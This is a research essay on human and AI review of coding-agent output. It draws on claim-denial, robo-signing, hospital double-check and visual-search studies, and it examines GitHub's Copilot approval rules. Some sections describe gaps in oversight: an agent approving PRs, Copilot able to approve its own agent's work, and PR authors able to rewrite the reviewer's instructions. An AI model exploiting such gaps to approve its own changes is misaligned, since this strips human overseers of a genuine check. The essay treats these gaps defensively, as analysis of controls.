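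Even if that is right, the doctors had little independent evidence. The software had already compared the procedure and the diagnosis with Cigna's policy. A doctor who repeated the comparison could catch a software fault, but could not tell whether a clinic had entered the wrong code or a patient had a good reason for an unusual test. Evidence of either would be in the patient's file, if anywhere.

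Cigna's better defence is that doctors could rely on coverage policies drawn from peer-reviewed research. If the medical judgment went into the policy, one careful review of the policy could cover thousands of identical cases, and the signature on each denial would matter much less. The patients reply that California law and their plans entitled each of them to a doctor's decision. Either way, a software team can't use this defence, because a coding agent writes a new change for every task rather than applying a fixed list that somebody can approve once.

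The lawsuit is still undecided. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd found that none of the six plaintiffs had adequately stated a claim for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He let three of them continue with claims that Cigna breached its duties to plan members or violated California's unfair competition law. One of the three left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain.

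Later that month, the parties proposed a new timetable in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would have until October 29, 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and arguments on that request would end in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. The 1.2-second figure comes from Cigna's internal documents, but Cigna disputes it and no court has ruled on it.

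### Why the signers stopped reading

| Signer | Workload | Time per item | What the signer looked at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMAC team leader, 2010 | About 400 documents a day | 72 seconds at most | Figures, borrower's name, due date, authority to sign |
| OneWest vice president, 2009 | About 150 documents a day | 4 to 30 seconds | Authority to sign, notary's wording |
| Cigna medical director, 2022 | 121,000 denials in two months | 1.2 seconds (average for all the doctors) | Disputed |

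The number of items in these jobs never depended on how long a check takes. GMAC's law firms sent about 400 requests a day because that many loans needed paperwork. At Stephan's own low estimate of five minutes each, the requests would have taken 33 hours a day, or a little over four full-time signers. His team had 14 people to print, stamp and send documents, but only Stephan signed them. A software team can make the same mistake if developers start agent sessions without asking how many hours the reviewers have.

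Refusing a document also takes the signer longer than approving it. Suppose a signer needs one minute to approve a document and 30 minutes to deal with a faulty one by finding the problem, writing to the law firm and explaining the delay. If 2% of 400 documents are faulty, catching all eight takes four extra hours. A careful signer therefore falls well behind a careless one, while borrowers bear the consequences of the careless signer's mistakes.

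People can sign documents in bulk without a financial motive. Stephan testified that no part of his pay depended on the number of documents he signed. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, but the reporting doesn't establish whether the scorecard affected their pay.

Signing in batches makes refusal harder still. If 2% of items are faulty, the chance that a batch of 50 contains at least one is:

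*1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64, or 64%*

A doctor who refused to sign any batch containing an error would have to stop nearly two batches out of three and then search each one for the bad claim, while approving the whole batch takes one click. The same would be true of a reviewer who approved 50 agent-written pull requests together.

Finally, a signature looks the same whether or not the signer read the document. A judge looking at one of Stephan's affidavits saw a name, a title and a notary's stamp. His signing practice came out because lawyers questioned him under oath. Cigna's denial letters also carried a doctor's name, and the company's internal records revealed how fast the doctors were signing them. Cigna had been counting its doctors' cases and using the counts to show them how fast they were working.

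### Why auditors want more than a signature

Auditors face this problem whenever a company's control is a manager's review. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, had found audit firms accepting weak evidence that controls worked. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) states that confirming somebody signed off on a review provides little or no evidence by itself that the review was effective.

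A sign-off records that someone approved something, but a review requires a comparison that could have led to rejection. To test a review, the auditor therefore has to find out what the manager expected, how big a difference would have led to questions, and what happened when such differences came up. For example, a manager who compares spending with the budget each month but looks into only differences above $1 million will miss a $300,000 error, even when reading carefully. The auditor also needs evidence that the reports the manager relied on were complete and accurate.

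The PCAOB's main standard for auditing internal controls, AS 2201, ranks the ways to test a control by how much evidence they usually produce. From least to most evidence, they are asking people about the control, watching them perform it, inspecting the documents, and repeating the check oneself.

Robo-signing doesn't fit that ranking well. Repeating the checks on GMAC's files would mostly have confirmed that the borrowers were in default. That would have shown that the law firms were usually right, but provided little evidence of whether Stephan read anything. Questioning him was much more informative. Auditors normally distrust interviews because people tend to say they did their jobs properly, but Stephan and Johnson-Seck admitted under oath that they didn't read what they signed.

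An auditor who applied the PCAOB's approach to merges would give little weight to a page of green approval marks. At one startup, an agent session had submitted the approvals. Better evidence would be a reviewer's question about the Irish postcode rule, a test that the reviewer wrote, or a faulty change that the reviewer sent back. Approval times are also useful, but only for identifying reviews that were too quick. A reviewer who approves a 1,500-line diff 40 seconds after it arrives has not read it properly, but one who approves it two days later may have studied every line or may have been busy with something else.

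## Studies of double-checking in hospitals and of searching for rare targets

Nobody knows how many bad affidavits Jeffrey Stephan would have caught if he had read them all. Hospital researchers can better measure how many errors a check catches, because they can watch two nurses check a dose and then look up whether it was right. Psychologists plant the errors themselves, so they know exactly how many each person missed.

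### Two nurses checking one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the patient gets them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer, and then they compare answers. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and asking, "Four millilitres for bed six, right?" If the prescription was for 0.4 ml, the second nurse has to notice the mistake with the wrong number already in mind. The maker's email primed both Revlon reviewers similarly, and an agent's description primes anyone who reads it before the diff.

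Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors by comparing the observers' notes with the medical records. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

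| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses nearly always followed the double-checking rule, but the second nurse hardly ever checked independently. Double-checking had no clear link with errors on these doses. The odds ratio was 0.89 (below 1 means fewer errors with a double-check), with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.21. Given that range, primed checks may still reduce errors by a useful amount, and 36 independent checks are far too few to show how well independent checking works.

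Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses. Nurses double-checked 416 of them, and errors on those doses were less likely (odds ratio 0.71) and potentially less serious. A nurse who asks for a check may have a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something to look for. But careful nurses, who would make fewer errors anyway, may also ask for checks more often. The study can't separate these explanations because the checks weren't assigned at random.

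Earlier research doesn't settle whether double-checking reduces medication errors. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often staff followed the policy. Only three of the 13 explained whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so the studies give hospitals little evidence on whether independent checks work.

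*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) discusses an older experiment in which there were 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one, so the second nurse prevented 0.86 errors per 1,000 doses. In Westbrook's hospital, a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Combining the two results, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. That could be worthwhile for chemotherapy but not for vitamin tablets. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices takes roughly this view in its reply to Koyama's review, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agrees that good studies are scarce, but still wants hospitals to use independent checks judiciously.

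Simulations give some idea of how double-checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors occurred before the nurses' double-check, which could have caught them, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses discussed the faulty step and still missed the error, so in the other 15 they presumably never discussed it. These were emergencies, where checking is especially hard. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, which tested hospital staff in a room with eight planted hazards, participants identified or avoided a median of six hazards but carried out a median of only one of the seven double-check steps.

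### When each person relies on the other

A second checker can also make the first person less careful. When several people share a task, each feels less responsible for the result and may leave the hard part to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Schwappach and colleagues mention it as one objection to double-checking.

Suppose a nurse working alone makes errors in 1% of doses, but is less careful when a colleague will check and makes errors in 2%. The colleague then has to catch half of the errors to bring the rate back to 1%. In a primed check, where the colleague already knows the first nurse's answer, they may not catch that many.

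Expecting human review probably doesn't make a coding agent careless, but the people who work with it might become careless. The developer may write a vaguer task because they expect a reviewer to catch any misunderstanding, while the reviewer may skim the code because the tests passed. Each relies on a check that the other person, or the agent, may not have done.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses skip these checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Nurses also skip them when the risk seems low. More staff would help with most of these problems, but the risk would still seem low because most doses are correct.

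### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect.

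The effect also seems to occur among experts doing their normal jobs. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of these showed cancer, but they were added so gradually that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, up from 0.3%. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session lasting about three hours.

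| | Routine work (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists had missed 15 cancers in routine work. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So the cancers were visible, at least to someone who expected to see a lot of cancer. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, but if anything that should have made them less careful, since no patient's treatment depended on it.

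In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players were looking for all 78 illegal items at once, so the rarity of each item seems to matter as well as the rarity of targets in general. A reviewer who often finds missing tests could still be bad at spotting a type of security hole that turns up once a year.

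### A shifted threshold, or a wandering mind

The usual explanation is that people change their decision threshold, meaning how suspicious something must look before they report it. A sensible threshold depends on how common targets are and on the cost of each kind of mistake. The rule is to report a target only if:

*strength of the evidence > odds against a target × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)*

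The strength of the evidence here means how many times likelier the image would be if a target were present than if it were absent. At 50% prevalence the odds against a target are 1 to 1, and at 1% they are 99 to 1. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, a radiologist would need evidence 99 times as strong to report a cancer at 1% prevalence as at 50%. This caution is reasonable when someone thinks they have seen a flying saucer, an example from Evans and colleagues, but much less so in cancer screening, where a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

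The radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in their routine work. In the standard statistical model of such decisions, a change in threshold alone that raised misses from 12% to 30% should have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. However, 50 healthy cases are too few to be confident about this.

People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses in their experiments were hasty responses by people who had seen the target and could correct themselves if given the chance. If some code reviewers also approve in haste, a short delay before merging might let them correct the mistake, but it wouldn't help with faults they never noticed.

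A recent experiment casts doubt on the threshold explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for a T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants answered a question about whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect, and adding target prevalence often did little to improve the predictions. This surprised the researchers, who cautiously concluded that prevalence probably still has some direct effect. The results rely on people's reports of their own attention, and the questions may have drawn them back to the task.

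The effect is hard to eliminate, whatever its cause. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several remedies that failed. The effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, and when an eye tracker was used to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Studies of using two searchers have had mixed results, which should worry a team that plans to deal with rare faults by requiring a second approval.

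Rarer faults are still an improvement overall, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose an agent improves so that 1% of its changes are faulty instead of 10%, and reviewers' miss rate rises from 12% to 30%, as the radiologists' did. Out of 1,000 changes, the number of faults that get through would fall from 12 to three. That is a fourfold reduction, even though the agent made only a tenth as many faults. These miss rates come from people looking at pictures, and a fault in code has no typical shape to search for, so the figures for code review could be quite different.

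### Checking an AI's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it produces two kinds of mistake. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting an agent's false claim that a function is unused, and an error of omission by overlooking the rejected D6W postcode because every test passed.

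In recent experiments, the size of the bias varied a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, as rejecting a faulty pull request does, or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

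*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants identified something themselves, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong suggestion fairly rarely, at rates of 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other. But the experiment measured only errors of commission, and answering before seeing the AI's suggestion is a known way to reduce over-reliance. Code reviewers rarely do this, because they normally see the agent's solution before thinking of their own.

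Experts may be less prone to automation bias than crowdworkers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's crowdwork site for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and similar studies that did find bias found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

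*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, cites some research in which people under time pressure relied on automation more and some in which they relied on it less. The evidence on mental workload is clearer. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a well-known review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people are especially likely to skip verification when they have a lot to think about.

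Explanations from the AI do not reliably reduce over-reliance on it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether those were right or wrong. Explanations do reduce over-reliance when they make verifying the answer much easier than solving the problem alone, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. By that standard, an agent should give the reviewer an example to run, such as a D6W address and the expected result, instead of three paragraphs on why the code is correct. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similar risk in the review system it proposes, where people may accept detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions without verifying them, but it does not measure how often this happens.

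Anyone measuring automation bias also has to count how often reviewers reject good work, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault but is useless.

### When a close look pays

Suppose a reviewer cares only about their own time. A close look is then worthwhile only if:

*defect rate × reviewer's own cost of a miss > cost of looking*

Suppose a close look takes a reviewer five minutes, and a missed fault later takes the reviewer 60 minutes to repair and explain. If 10% of an agent's changes are faulty, approving without looking loses the reviewer an average of six minutes per change, so looking saves time. If the agent improves and only 2% are faulty, the average loss falls to 1.2 minutes, and the reviewer is better off not looking. The break-even defect rate is 5 ÷ 60, or 8.3%.

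A better agent can therefore get worse checking, and the team can even end up with more faults. Assume that a close look catches 90% of them, which still makes looking worthwhile at a 10% defect rate (5.4 minutes against five):

| | Weaker agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes per 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Does a close look pay the reviewer? | Yes | No |
| Faults merged | 1 | 2 |

The company would often want the reviewer to keep looking. If each merged fault takes up ten hours of other people's time, a reviewer who reads 100 of the better agent's changes spends 500 minutes and saves colleagues 1,080 minutes, but saves only 108 minutes of their own time.

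The reviewer also has to guess the defect rate. A reviewer who stops looking for faults won't find them, so the agent seems even more reliable and looking seems even less worthwhile. This could be one reason that reviewers' approval rates change with experience.

### Norms, liability and learning

Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and many would read the code anyway because they think it is their job. Professional norms do have some effect. The nurses in Westbrook's study attempted nearly all the required double-checks, although each check took several minutes and most doses were presumably fine. But nearly all of those checks were primed. It is easier to enforce a rule that two nurses stand over a syringe, which colleagues can see, than a rule that the second nurse does the calculation.

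Liability makes a miss worse for the reviewer. If a missed fault set the reviewer back 600 minutes instead of 60, the break-even defect rate would fall to 0.83%, and the better agent's changes would be well worth reading. Radiologists already work under this kind of pressure. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes breast imaging as a field with a high risk of lawsuits, yet nearly half of the missed cancers are visible on earlier images when someone looks again. Part of the problem is that people miss things even when they are trying. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) notes that people reliably miss 5–10% of clearly visible targets in a simple search for a T among Ls, and penalties for misses like these would mostly punish bad luck.

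*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that offering unequal rewards for different targets helped people find rare ones quickly and accurately, but that prevalence had the stronger effect when reward and prevalence favoured different targets. The incentive argument is therefore incomplete, since a checker may intend to look closely and still miss a rare fault.

A reviewer who reads a change will understand the system better next week. If that understanding is worth four minutes, the net time spent on a five-minute review is one minute, and the break-even rate drops to 1.7%, just low enough to justify reviewing the 2% agent's changes. This may be the best reason for a conscientious engineer to keep reading a good agent's code, but it depends on the reviewer learning something. Research on knowledge work cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that fluent AI assistance left people feeling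 they understood a lot when they had learned the least.

### Planting errors

A team can restore reviewers' incentive to look by planting faults and checking who finds them. Suppose 2% of the better agent's pull requests contain real faults, and the team plants enough more to bring the total to 9%. If missing a planted fault means an hour of retraining, and missing a real one also takes up an hour of the reviewer's time, approving without looking loses the reviewer 5.4 minutes per pull request on average. That is more than the five minutes a look takes.

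Airports have done something like this for years with threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener gets immediate feedback after finding or missing it, and the system records the result. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

Becker and colleagues tested the principle on students searching for rare letters. In one experiment, adding displays with planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with hardly any false alarms. The students improved even without feedback on the planted targets, which suggests the main benefit came from making targets seem more common. Feedback probably also helped, since students who got it were more accurate overall.

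However, when the researchers planted only Ts or only Os, people searching for both letters got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often. A software team that plants only missing error handling may therefore train its reviewers to look for that, without helping them find wrong assumptions about Irish postcodes. The team would need a large, varied stock of faults, preferably based on ones that had reached customers.

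There is less evidence from real checking jobs. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that hadn't, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram. The evidence does not clearly favor planting errors over adding a second reader, though planting errors might be cheaper.

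Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied images of planted threats from a large European airport. Roughly one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Threats that lined up oddly with the rest of the bag were easier to find, but the effect was small. Screeners missed 11.7% of the planted threats, and would have missed 12.8% without the oddly aligned ones. Code may be harder to fake convincingly, since a reviewer could notice that a planted fault doesn't match the agent's usual style or is unrelated to the task.

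A good score on planted threats doesn't guarantee good performance against real attackers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, about eight times the rate at the European airport. After covert tests in September 2015, the inspector general responsible for US airport security found failures in technology and procedures as well as errors by screeners, according to testimony at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing.

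Scoring individuals takes a lot of data. If a reviewer misses three of 20 planted faults, their true miss rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, therefore advise pooling results and using a large library of representative threats. In 2016, GAO reported that some US airports were not sending their results to the national database as required, which limited the use of those results for training.

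The economist David Rahman gives the theory behind planted errors in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). Rahman asks how an employer can get a monitor to put in effort that nobody else can observe. If workers always behave, a monitor can report "all fine" every day without looking and always be right. Rahman's solution is to have a worker secretly misbehave now and then, and to pay the monitor according to whether the report matches what the employer knows happened. The employer has to accept slightly less than perfect behavior from workers to get a monitor who looks.

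In a simple version, the monitor earns a bonus for each planted fault found, and the bonus has to be at least:

*cost of looking ÷ share of items with a planted fault*

If checking an item takes five minutes and 5% of items contain planted faults, the bonus must be worth 100 minutes of the monitor's time. At 1%, it must be worth 500 minutes. A team can plant fewer faults if it raises the bonus, but it must still plant some.

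The scheme also depends on the people who plant the faults not warning the reviewers. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, models a chain of self-interested guardians who monitor one another, where any two neighbors can make a corrupt deal to avoid punishment. In this model, nobody monitors unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited. Most engineers are more conscientious than these guardians, but even a friendly warning that the next pull request is a test would spoil the exercise.

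An airport screener who misses a projected bomb endangers no one, because the bomb is only a picture, but a reviewer who approves a pull request containing a planted fault could send faulty code to customers. The platform would have to block the merge even after the reviewer approves, much as Evans and colleagues kept their test mammograms out of the hospital's official reports.

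## GitHub's rules on who may approve an agent's work

Branch protection can require an approval before a merge, but GitHub also needs a rule about whose approval counts. When people write the code, nobody can approve a pull request opened from their own account. When an agent writes it, the right rule depends on who the maker is.

### Who the maker is

The agent writes the code, but the developer who assigned the task also has a stake in the result. Accountants would bar both the buyer and the clerk from approving the bench payment, without deciding which one was the "real" maker. The same approach suits coding agents, with neither the agent nor the developer who directed it approving the pull request.

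GitHub's records increasingly name both the agent and the person who assigned its task. Copilot is GitHub's AI assistant, and one version of it works as a coding agent. Since December 2025, GitHub has automatically made a developer who assigns a task to Copilot an assignee too (GitHub, 2025). The agent's commits (saved sets of changes) list Copilot as author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. They also link permanently to the agent's session logs, according to *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (GitHub, 2026).

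In June 2026 GitHub began including Copilot's pull requests in searches for a developer's own work. Its new dashboard lists the author as "username with Copilot" (*Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*, 2026). These labels are mostly for convenience and credit. GitHub's approval rule has more practical effect, because it treats the person who asked for the work much like an author.

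### The requester rule

Suppose Ana asks Copilot to fix the Irish postcode form, and her team requires one approval before a merge. Ana can review and approve the pull request, but GitHub says her approval "won't count toward the required number of approvals". The merge stays blocked until someone else, such as her colleague Ben, approves it.

The rule was slightly stricter during the agent's public preview in 2025, when a developer who had assigned the task could not approve the pull request at all. Now Ana can approve it, which gives the team a record that she accepted the code, but her approval does not count, so Ben's is still required.

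Without this rule, an agent would give Ana an easy way around maker-checker. GitHub wouldn't let her approve a hidden login she had written herself, but she could ask an agent to write it, approve it as someone else's code, and put it into the product alone. The rule also helps with honest mistakes. If Ana wrongly believes that every Irish postcode starts with a letter and two digits, she may put that in the task and then look for it in the diff. Ben might believe it too, but there is a chance he would know better.

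Copilot's limited permissions support the rule. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent can push code to only one branch and never directly to the main one. By default, GitHub's automated workflows, which often include the tests, don't run on the agent's changes until a person with write access allows them. GitHub requires this because workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. Allowing workflows to run is a separate decision from approving the merge, and a team can turn off the requirement.

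### Where the rule doesn't apply

The requester rule only affects teams that already require approvals. If Ana's team doesn't, she can merge Copilot's work by herself.

As GitHub describes the rule, it covers only the person who asked for the pull request, not people who join in later. Anyone with write access can instruct Copilot by mentioning it in a comment, so Ben could tell it to rewrite half the change and then approve the result. His approval would apparently count, even though he had become one of the makers. Another GitHub setting requires approval from someone other than the person who pushed the latest code, but that may not help here because Copilot, not Ben, would have pushed it.

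Many agents work through a developer's own account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup where every agent did. GitHub's ordinary rule still stops a developer from approving pull requests that an agent opened from their account. But the agent can use the same account to approve a colleague's pull request, and GitHub records this as the developer's approval.

Giving the agent its own account solves that problem but can create another. GitHub's requester rule applies to GitHub's own agent. If a different agent opens a pull request from its own bot account, the bot is the author, and the ordinary rule presumably wouldn't stop Ana from approving work she requested. Clinton's advice to give every agent its own identity therefore improves the records but may weaken the approval rule.

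A separate account also doesn't stop agents from approving pull requests, because on GitHub the permission to open them includes the permission to review them. Manji suggests requiring approval from a "code owner" and listing only people as code owners. Agents could still comment, but their approvals wouldn't meet the requirement. A person would have to approve, but not necessarily a second person, since Ana might be a code owner.

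A team of one can't follow the requester rule. If Ana works alone and requires an approval, she can merge a Copilot pull request only by bypassing her own settings. She will probably turn the requirement off, and then she needs the kind of substitute GAO recommends to small offices, such as closer monitoring after the merge.

### Copilot becomes a checker

Since September 2026, Ana has had another option, which is approval by GitHub's AI reviewer. The reviewer, also called Copilot, already left comments on pull requests. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that its reviews would also state whether it considers a pull request ready to approve. This assessment doesn't count towards the merge requirements. But if an administrator turns approvals on, Copilot can submit an approval that counts "the same way a teammate's approval would", according to GitHub's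 guide to the reviewer.

The feature is in public preview and off by default. A company can leave it off everywhere or let each organisation or repository (a project's store of code) decide. Repository administrators can also limit it to certain file paths so that Copilot can, for example, approve changes to the help pages but not to the login code. If someone pushes new code after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does with a human reviewer's approval.

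In late August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's full reviews to pull requests written by Copilot's own agent. The guide contains no exception that would stop Copilot from approving them. The requester rule doesn't clearly prevent this either. Its earlier wording required approval from "someone else", while GitHub's newer *Review output from Copilot* uses the phrase "another reviewer", which could describe Copilot.

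If one approval is required, the number of people who have to take part, not counting whoever presses the merge button, is:

| Who opens the pull request | Copilot approvals off | Copilot approvals on |
|---|---|---|
| A developer | 2 | 1 |
| Copilot's agent, at a developer's request | 2 | 1 |
| A bot, on a schedule | 1 | 0 |

So if a team turns the feature on and changes nothing else, the two-person rule no longer applies to the files the feature covers. The team can keep a second person involved by requiring two approvals, because Copilot can supply only one of them. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes another option, a setting that requires a named team to approve changes to chosen files. GitHub's example requires two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files.

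### How good a checker is it?

Copilot's reviewer is a separate program from the agent, but it isn't very independent of it because it reads the pull request's title and description along with the code. The agent's account of the change can therefore influence the review, as it would a person's.

The reviewer also takes its instructions from the branch under review. A team can keep a file of review instructions in its repository, such as a security checklist. If a pull request changes that file, the reviewer follows the changed version. GitHub does this so that developers can test new instructions before merging them, which is reasonable if the reviewer only comments. If it can also approve, whoever writes a pull request can change the instructions used to approve it. A team that turns approvals on should at least require a person to approve any change to the instruction files.

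GitHub reported in a November 30 post, which appears in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), that the cheapest version of Copilot's reviewer found 57% of the real issues in pull requests, at a median of $0.19 per review. The middle version found 61% for $1.18, and the most thorough found 67% for $7.90. GitHub estimated these shares from issues that other agents or people had found. Issues that everybody missed aren't counted, so the true shares are probably lower. The figures also cover only the reviewer's comments, so they don't show how often Copilot would approve a faulty change.

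The same post shows that AI reviewers also make shared errors. If three reviews were independent and each had a 60% chance of finding a bug, at least one would find it 94% of the time. But GitHub saw diminishing returns after the third run, because some bugs are hard for a given model to find even over repeated runs. Using two different models instead of one brought a modest improvement, raising the share of critical bugs found in GitHub's tests from 61.3% to 66.2% at the same price of $3 per pull request. The middle version uses only OpenAI's models, so if a team's agent also runs on one, the checker may miss some of the same errors as the maker.

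GitHub advises customers to use Copilot's code reviewer "to supplement human reviews, not to replace them". This is hard to reconcile with letting Copilot's approval replace a teammate's. The advice matters because Copilot already does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

### What outside rules require

Some companies can't freely choose their own approval rule because customers, card networks or regulators require certain controls. Only some of these requirements specify that the approver must be a person.

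SOC 2 is an audit that software companies often undergo to reassure customers about security. Under its criterion CC8.1, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. As Manji points out, CC8.1 doesn't require review by two people. The company chooses its own controls and has to show the auditor that they work. CC8.1 also covers emergency changes, for which later approval can be acceptable if the company follows a recorded procedure.

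PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, is more specific. Under requirement 6.2.3.1 of version 4.0, a company that reviews its custom code by hand must use a reviewer who is not the author and who knows about secure coding. Management must also approve the change before release. The requirement doesn't apply to automated reviews, which the standard also allows. The standard predates the widespread use of coding agents and doesn't define who the author is when an agent writes the code. If the agent counts as the author, Ana could review the code.

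The EU's rule for financial firms deals with that problem better, perhaps by accident. The rule, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), covers all changes to a firm's software. The relevant article, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management*, requires "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them. Ana requested the change, so she can't approve it, whoever counts as its author. However, the article separates "functions" rather than people, so a bank could try to argue that an AI reviewer run by its risk department is an independent function. That would be much harder to argue for a reviewer that follows instructions from the developer's own branch.

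Article 38 in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* is a simplified version for smaller financial firms. It requires a procedure for recording and testing changes, but doesn't repeat the wording about independent functions.

SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering, is the strictest of the four. At the highest level in SLSA's *Source*, "two trusted persons" must review every change to a protected branch, to prevent one person from changing the software alone. An older version of SLSA defines trusted persons as those with authority to maintain the project. It gives an example of a project with only one such person, and a project like that can't meet the requirement however many agents it uses.

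Even Ben's approval may not be enough for SLSA. When Ana writes code herself, she presumably knows what is in it, so Ben is the second person to examine it. But Ana may never have read the diff if Copilot wrote it, which would leave Ben as the only reviewer. Her approval is therefore useful as evidence that a second person looked, even though GitHub doesn't count it.

| Rule | Who must review or approve | Can the person who assigned the task do it alone? | Is Copilot's approval enough? |
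|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | Nobody in particular | Possibly | Possibly |
| PCI DSS, 6.2.3.1 | A person other than the author, plus management | Unclear | No, but the rule covers only manual reviews |
| EU, Article 17 | A function independent of those requesting and implementing the change | No | Unclear |
| SLSA, highest level | Two trusted persons | No | No |

These are interpretations of the wording, and an auditor or regulator may disagree. But a company that turns on Copilot's approvals could lose its SLSA level and still get a clean SOC 2 report, so a customer can't tell from a passed audit whether two people looked at the code.

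### A maker with nothing to lose

Separation of duties works partly by frightening people. A dishonest clerk who thinks only about money will submit a false invoice if:

*chance of getting away with it × gain > chance of getting caught × penalty*

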